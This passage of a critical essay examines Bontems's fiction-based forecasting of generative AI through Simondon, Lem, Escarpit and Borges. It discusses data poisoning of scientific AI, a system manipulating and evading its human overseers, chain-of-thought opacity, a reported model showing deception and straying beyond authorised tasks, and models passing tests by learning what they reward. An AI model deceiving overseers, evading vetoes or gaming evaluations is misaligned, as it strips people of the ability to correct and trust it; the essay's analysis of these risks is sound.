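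They therefore recommend technologies that already exist, at least as small prototypes, and have moderate effects that appear quickly. They would not run an experiment on Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which supersonic flying cars bring about the end of nation states, because the technology is too remote, its effects take generations, and it changes everything at once. For AI, they suggest narrower applications, such as medical triage, and advise against experiments on the scenarios that would change civilisation most.

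Fiction and experiment combine well on smaller questions. A story can suggest that letting agents will turn away people who stammer, and an experiment can check whether participants playing the agent do so. But Bontems mostly wants fiction to explore how a technology might change a whole political order. Nobody can test a new form of government this way, so fiction about one remains a hypothesis, however convincing it feels.

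### Defence fiction and SPREADS

French institutions were commissioning science fiction long before Johnson named the practice. According to Michaud's *Le programme Red Team de l'armée française* (2025), the electricity company EDF began in 1979, and France Télécom made dozens of short films between 1997 and 2003. The army's Red Team, which dates from 2019, has science-fiction authors and soldiers work together to imagine conflicts between 2030 and 2060. In one story, people who refuse an identity chip form a stateless pirate nation and attack a space elevator in French Guiana. In another, communities live inside virtual versions of reality, and the army struggles to evacuate people who do not believe there is an emergency.

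Michaud calls the settings of these stories "dysperformative", meaning that the authors describe a danger so that the army will prevent it. If a warning works, the danger never occurs, so outsiders can hardly judge the programme by what happens. They also can't read most of the stories, because the army classifies them and releases two a year. Michaud also finds that most of the imaginary technologies in the public stories already existed in popular fiction. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, put a space elevator in a novel in 1979. This weakens the case for fiction as a source of new technical ideas. The Red Team's authors seem to contribute more by fitting familiar devices to the army's particular worries.

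SPREADS, a research project on risk scenarios in which Bontems takes part, uses fiction in a similar way. France's national research agency (ANR) describes the project in *Scenarios of Potential Risks Evolution through Algorithms and Data in Sciences* and lists it under a defence call on cognitive warfare, with a grant of €289,440 for 36 months from December 2022. Cléo Collomb, of an institute for space and telecommunications law, coordinates the project, and the CEA and the Institut Pasteur are partners. Its hypothesis is that an enemy could sabotage a society's ability to think by corrupting its scientific knowledge. Researchers increasingly rely on algorithms, and an attacker who tampers with the data can bias what an AI system learns in ways that are hard to notice.

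The plan has three phases. The team first identifies openings for attack through fieldwork at the Institut Pasteur. It then imagines how attackers might exploit them, while countermeasures are developed separately at the CEA's teaching institute. Finally, it compares the two sets of scenarios and turns them into a game or interactive story that uses chance to generate more scenarios. Keeping attack and defence separate at the start is a sensible precaution, because defenders who write their own attack scenarios tend to choose attacks they can defeat. The team also planned to explore a "total cognitive war", in which rival powers spread infectious fictions and make their research secret. ANR's description covers only the plans, so it is not evidence of whether the method found risks that a conventional security review would have missed.

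### Multiversalism

Bontems also wants fiction to serve political change. In 2025 he and his co-authors published the manifesto of Multiversalism in the magazine *Solaris*. He describes Multiversalism as a philosophical, scientific, artistic and experimental movement, and Polytechnique Insights lists him as director of a book series of the same name. The movement relies on cognitive estrangement, the critic Darko Suvin's term for the effect of placing readers in a world that differs from theirs in ways they can reason about. Readers may then see their own world as less inevitable.

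Multiversalists pair the "what if?" of imagination with the "yes, but" of critical reason. Lehoucq's public talks show how this can work, whether or not he would call himself a multiversalist. The OpenAgenda announcement of one talk, *Et si la Terre était ailleurs*, includes the question of whether people would have discovered the laws of celestial mechanics as quickly if the Earth orbited a double star. A "yes, but" reply might be that two suns would make the planets' paths much harder to work out. The storyteller then has to imagine astronomers who take longer to discover the laws, or who begin from different evidence.

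The movement draws mainly on the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher, who used the term "capitalist realism" for the widespread sense that capitalism is the only workable system and that nobody can imagine a coherent alternative. Bontems links this to Fisher's ideas of "reflexive impotence", in which those who see the damage most clearly feel least able to act, and "lost futures", the abandoned political projects that still haunt the present. Bontems accepts Fisher's diagnosis but resists his melancholy. He thinks the desire for other futures has survived, and that writers can return to moments when history could have gone differently and imagine what might have followed. He also wants philosophers to do this in practice as well as in theory, working with scientists, artists and practitioners.

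Fisher came out of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, formed at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, which mixed philosophy with cyberpunk fiction. Its central figure was Nick Land, whose "theory-fiction" Bontems calls a perverse application of science-fiction prototyping. He accuses Land of confusing science with fiction and of moving to an openly "techno-fascist" position in which violently unequal dystopias serve as self-fulfilling prophecies. Bontems is imprecise in associating Land's accelerationism with a 2013 manifesto that Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek wrote from the left and partly against Land. The main contrast still holds, since the Red Team writes dystopias to prevent them, while Land, on Bontems's account, wrote them to help bring them about. But readers could not always tell the purpose from the story, which is a problem for anyone who uses fiction this way.

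Bontems openly prefers ecological, socialist, libertarian and even anarchist futures. That is legitimate in a movement that wants to widen political choice, and it fits the aims of prospective. But such preferences would be a poor basis for selecting forecasts, because being attractive does not make a future more likely.

He also complains that companies and state institutions use collective techniques of science and fiction in a depoliticised form, and he wants to restore their political meaning. As an example of fiction with political force, he cites the young people who have taken the manga *One Piece* as a symbol of their fight against the established order. His complaint is in tension with SPREADS's dependence on defence money, although that funding does not prove that the project is depoliticised. The team planned to release its work under a Creative Commons licence and take it to public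 exhibitions as well as strategy schools, and it treated secrecy in research as part of the danger. But a funding call on cognitive warfare directs attention to hostile powers and how to stop them. A Multiversalist would also ask who owns the databases and who decides what research they serve.

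## What the method says about generative AI

Bontems applies both parts of his method to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns learned from large amounts of data. In his article on AI and scientific fictions, he first asks whether Simondon's study of machines can be applied to a technology whose workings nobody fully understands. He then uses three works from the 1960s to anticipate how generative AI might affect politics and people's minds.

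### Calculation, writing and opacity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Bontems denies that this is writing. A text in the strict sense has a sender, a receiver and a situation that connects them, and a model can only simulate these. Readers therefore face a new kind of document that looks like a text although nobody wrote it.

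Bontems borrows the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim. Simondon had taken up a similar idea in 1953 from Pierre de Latil, an early writer on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things). Latil thought a calculating machine could spare people from thinking as a car spares them from walking. Bontems adds that comparing a model with a brain explains one obscure thing by another. That is a good reason not to assume that the two work alike, and equally a reason not to be sure how much they differ.

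Models are opaque in a weak sense because no human brain could repeat all their calculations. They may also be opaque in a stronger sense if they sort the world into categories foreign to human thought, though Bontems treats this as a hypothesis. Either kind of opacity would make genetic mechanology difficult to apply, because the analyst has to start by identifying a technical scheme.

Bontems answers that the opacity is relative. Engineers know the general principle of the transformer, the design behind most language models, even when they cannot follow a particular calculation. He compares this knowledge with Simondon's pure scheme, the kind of principle that vacuum tubes and crystals share. Models also produce "chains of thought", intermediate steps written out before the answer, which he likens to a submarine surfacing now and then. He expects the technology to become more transparent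 as it concretizes, especially if people can compare different kinds of generative AI.

Simondon's air-cooled engine gives a reason to doubt this. Once its fins stiffened the metal as well as cooling it, nobody could alter them for one purpose without affecting the other. Concretization makes a machine more coherent but not necessarily easier to understand. A neural network whose parts each served many functions could be highly concrete and still opaque. The chains of thought are also weak evidence. On Bontems's own account they are additional calculated tokens, and they need not record the calculation that led to the answer.

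### The interpreting machine

Simondon suggested in a course he gave in 1968–69 that engineers might one day generalise the reading machine into an "interpreting machine", based on an elementary function such as autocorrelation. Autocorrelation measures how closely a signal resembles a shifted copy of itself. A recording of a drum that sounds every half second closely matches a copy delayed by half a second, so autocorrelation can reveal the rhythm without any prior knowledge of drums. Bontems thinks the idea fits models that learn by testing, billions of times, how likely a token is to occur among others.

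Autocorrelation loosely resembles what a transformer does, since both find structure in relations within the data. But autocorrelation compares a signal with itself at set distances, while a transformer learns which tokens are relevant to which others. Simondon also wrote only a sentence or two on the idea and gave no design or date, so this is more a suggestive remark than a forecast.

The reading machines themselves are a better argument for studying lineages, because their history fits the pattern Bontems described in 2009, in which small improvements stop helping and someone reorganises the whole system. Edmund Fournier's 1913 device gave each printed letter its own changing chord, and blind users read about one word a minute. After the Second World War, Haskins Laboratories built improved versions for American veterans, which raised the speed to five words a minute. In the late 1960s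 one of the designers, Alvin Liberman, realised that the letter-by-letter code was the obstacle. A machine had to recognise groups of letters that people pronounce together and speak them through a voice synthesiser. Ray Kurzweil brought the first practical reading machine to market in 1976.

The word "interpreting" matters more to him. In 1958, Simondon had reserved the role of living interpreter among machines for humans. Machines had already taken over the work of people who carried tools, and an interpreting machine might also displace humans from their central role in handling meaning. The history of reading machines cannot show what would follow, so Bontems turns to fiction.

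### An ocean that answers

In *Solaris* (1961), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, scientists on a space station study a living ocean on the planet below. The ocean sends them figures drawn from their most intimate memories. The main character meets a double of his dead wife, who has the personality he remembers and cannot bear to be away from him. Bontems takes four features from this ocean. It is opaque, it is not an individual, the personalities it produces exist only in relation to someone, and it works on a far larger scale than the people who study it.

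He thinks generative AI has all four. The same network can serve one user as a stern chatbot and another as a flirtatious one. He argues that installing a copy on a single computer doesn't make it an individual, because the same scheme could run on any other machine. The relationship is still real for the user, and people can grow dependent on an artificial person even when they know that no such person exists.

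Bontems also argues that it is users who "hallucinate", whenever they mistake strings of tokens for the thoughts of an individual mind. Engineers use the word for AI output that sounds confident but is false. He thinks users should picture a global network running a large experiment in manipulation on everyone, rather than an assistant that serves them. Otherwise, he fears, society will start to treat the output as an oracle's.

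Here he draws a conclusion from the novel that goes beyond the evidence. Nobody in *Solaris* finds out what the ocean wants, or whether it wants anything. Chatbots, however, have owners who can compare versions to see which ones keep people talking, and a journalist or a court can investigate their reasons for doing so. An analyst who attributes the experiment to "the network" overlooks these owners.

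### Rule by black box

Lem returned to opaque systems in *Summa Technologiae*, a long essay on future technology. (Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, dates it to 1964, two years earlier than Bontems does.) Lem uses "intellectronics" for technology that amplifies thought as a crane amplifies muscle. If a government handed its economy to such a system and nobody, including the designers, could follow its calculations, the result would be what Lem calls a cryptocracy, a regime in which the source of power stays hidden. An insider in an ordinary secretive state could reveal who decides, but nobody in a cryptocracy has such a secret to leak.

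Bontems expects such a society to set up ethics committees, citizens' juries and parliamentary commissions. These bodies could not correct calculations they did not understand, so they could only veto decisions that looked absurd or dangerous. In time, the system would learn to get round the vetoes and manipulate the overseers.

In Lem's own example, the system manipulates no one. Its job is to keep living standards high. It calculates that the population is growing too fast and proposes adding a substance to the drinking water that lowers fertility. The human board rejects the proposal. Later the system detects that births fall as people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. It reports this and conceals nothing, because it has only the correlation. The board tests the medicine on animals, finds no effect on fertility and approves it. The effect arises only in combination with a treatment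 for baldness, which the animals are not given.

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Bontems uses "capitalist alignment" to mean that a system's owners have ruled out some changes, such as socialising the means of production or reducing the concentration of capital. Lem imagined the automatic "brain" of a steel mill concluding that stability required halving profits or nationalising the mill, and doubted that the owners would accept this. When such options are ruled out, the system makes worse decisions, people resist, and the authorities repress them. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* quotes Lem's remark that anyone who steadies a system by force replaces its self-organisation with violence, and connects the remark with his survival of the Nazi occupation of Poland.

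Lem was writing in a communist state, where it was presumably easier to set a failing regulator in a capitalist country. But the mechanism does not require a capitalist country, since a planning ministry could also forbid the regulator to interfere with the ministry's own privileges.

### The text machine

Robert Escarpit, who directed a literature institute in Bordeaux and wrote a daily column for *Le Monde*, published *Le Littératron* in 1964. He started from a real article on using computers to identify authors by how often they use particular words. He supposed that if a machine could analyse every existing text, it might also run the process backwards and produce any text on demand. One character calls the invention, roughly, a bullshit machine. Bontems uses the novel to anticipate false news, damaged diplomacy, machine-made literature, corrupted science, and right-wing populist speech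 that brings incompetent politicians to power.

Ansible's *Unpublished Curiosities* (2017) gives more of the plot. The machine extrapolates an astonishingly banal manifesto from voters' inner feelings, and the manifesto wins 85 per cent of the vote. A human author pirates the machine's hard-boiled thriller and wins the National Literary Prize. By the closing pages, the Literatron is out of fashion and its promoter is planning another gadget. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Escarpit, Robert*, the novel's main target is a system of research grants that rewards showy projects over useful ones. The novel is therefore closer to Bontems's criticism of innovation policy than to his fears about AI. Bontems concedes that Escarpit imagined one machine, not a technology that anyone could use on a large scale.

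In a theoretical book of 1981, Escarpit described a "situation of hyperdimension", which arises when a set of systems becomes so vast and varied that no institution can control the information passing through it. For example, a scientific journal that can check 200 submissions a month might suddenly receive 20,000 plausible ones. Even honest and competent editors would have to stop reading carefully or stop publishing most of what arrives. Bontems thinks generative AI could continuously overwhelm a whole society in this way, affecting how people perceive and imagine things as well as what they believe. The concept is more useful to a forecaster than the novel because it suggests something to measure, which is how much material reaches an institution compared with how much its staff can check.

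### The proposed remedy

Bontems suggests that letting intellectronic systems make government decisions could free a society from internal power struggles and from everything toxic in politics. AI would manage social and ecological needs defined through "cyber-democratic" procedures. He relies on a passage in which Lem distinguishes between regulating existing capitalist society and regulating a society designed on the basis of sociological research. He infers that the drift to authoritarianism comes from the task of preserving capitalism, so a system with a different task might avoid it.

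This is hard to reconcile with what he has said about overseers. If such systems learn to manipulate regulators, they could presumably also manipulate the assemblies that define needs, which would depend on the systems for figures about housing, energy and health. Giving the systems a better purpose doesn't solve the problem, because the system in Lem's fertility example already has a goal that most democratic assemblies would endorse, which is to keep living standards high.

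Lem saw the difficulty, and soon after the passage that Bontems quotes, he rejects this sort of remedy. He writes that even in a society designed from scratch, the regulator's goals would match the citizens' at first but might later diverge, and that a society cannot hand over the burden of deciding its own fate. He accepts machines that handle particular economic or administrative tasks, or that model society for researchers, provided that people still make the decisions.

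Bontems's remedy would need limits of this kind, such as separate systems that are easy to replace and sources of information that none of those systems controls. Assemblies would still have to decide which needs come first, and the struggle for power that he hopes to end would probably continue within them.

### Borges, and the choice of fictions

In *Fictions scientifiques*, Bontems (2025) turns from Lem to the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, whose *Ficciones* came out in 1944. The book, published in October 2025 as the first in the Multiversalism series, revisits Borges's stories in the light of current technology, through thought experiments that no longer need a fantastic premise. The publisher's summary lists eight questions, including whether an author can write after death, what happens when a government monitors people's dreams as decision trees, and whether a video game might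 convert digital twins to anarchism. Another is whether "voodoo science" will engulf the Web of Science, a database for finding and counting citations. That would be a case of hyperdimension in one institution.

The AI researchers Bottou and Schölkopf turned to Borges before Bontems did. In *Borges and AI* (2023), they complained that both enthusiasts and critics picture AI through science fiction about machines that wake up and rebel, and they looked to Borges for better images. Bontems also dislikes the image of the robot, but he thinks some science fiction avoids it.

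That freedom of choice is a serious problem for the article. Bontems picked Lem and Escarpit after chatbots had made them look prescient, but many other writers had also imagined text machines. SF Encyclopedia's *Wordmills* calls the idea old and describes most of the stories as jokes about other people's lifeless prose. Outland, an art magazine, traces the tradition back at least to Jonathan Swift and cites Roald Dahl's 1954 story in which a machine writes a bestseller in fifteen minutes and authors live by licensing their names. Salon (2023) compares ChatGPT with a propaganda machine in a Philip K. Dick novel published in the same year as *Le Littératron*. Writers also disagreed about government by machine. According to SF Encyclopedia, Isaac Asimov favoured it from 1950 onwards, so a planner who read widely in 1965 would have found both Lem's warning and Asimov's support.

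Suppose 100 old stories each contain five independent guesses about text machines, and each guess has one chance in five of coming true. About six of the stories will have at least three correct guesses by chance, and a critic who looks only at those six will be impressed.

The objection is strongest for *Solaris*, because Bontems selected four features from a novel that has many others, such as the ocean's control of its planet's orbit. It matters less for the tooth-decay example, which describes a mechanism that an engineer can look for in a real system regardless of when anyone rediscovered the book.

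### The article against 2026

The journal accepted the article in November 2025, so Bontems could not have fitted it to anything that happened in 2026.

The learning automata that Simondon described in 1980 could find optimal solutions to the problems they were given, but Bontems does not count this as invention. He reasons that only living beings have what Simondon called the pre-individual, a reserve of unrealised potential from which new forms arise. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than in human work of the past decade, so skill at finding them does not explain the wave. If Bontems's distinction means that machines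 cannot find the ideas needed to solve hard problems, these results are strong evidence against it.

A defender of the distinction between optimisation and invention could reply that this too was optimisation, because mathematicians had supplied the problems. But then no solution to a stated problem could count as invention, and the distinction becomes a thesis about the nature of living beings that can't be used to predict what AI will achieve. It would regain some predictive use if it meant that machines will not pose worthwhile problems of their own. AI models designed weak evaluations for METR, which is slight evidence for this, although the models were improving.

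METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives little reason for optimism about opacity. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A single review cannot show a trend, so opacity might still be decreasing from a higher level. Some of the opacity was also ordinary secrecy. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Disclosure could fix that, but not the kind of opacity that Lem described.

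OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September 2026, looks more like Lem's veto. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI judged the model by its behaviour and blocked it. Lem's board, however, faces a system that already runs the economy, whereas OpenAI stopped a product before release and could train another. The company was also vetoing its own work and had money at stake whichever way it decided. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Lem's worry would apply if the newer model passed because its training had taught it what the tests reward, and a pass alone cannot rule that out.

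The warning about dependence has the most direct data. A Gallup study, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice, so relationships of the kind Bontems describes are common. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek such a friend. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so chatbots don't seem to have replaced human company for most of them.

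Bontems claims that people remain attached to a program even when they know nobody is there. Researchers could test this by following new users for a year, regularly reminding half of them that they are talking to a program, and comparing how hard the two groups find it to stop, since people can use a program without depending on it.
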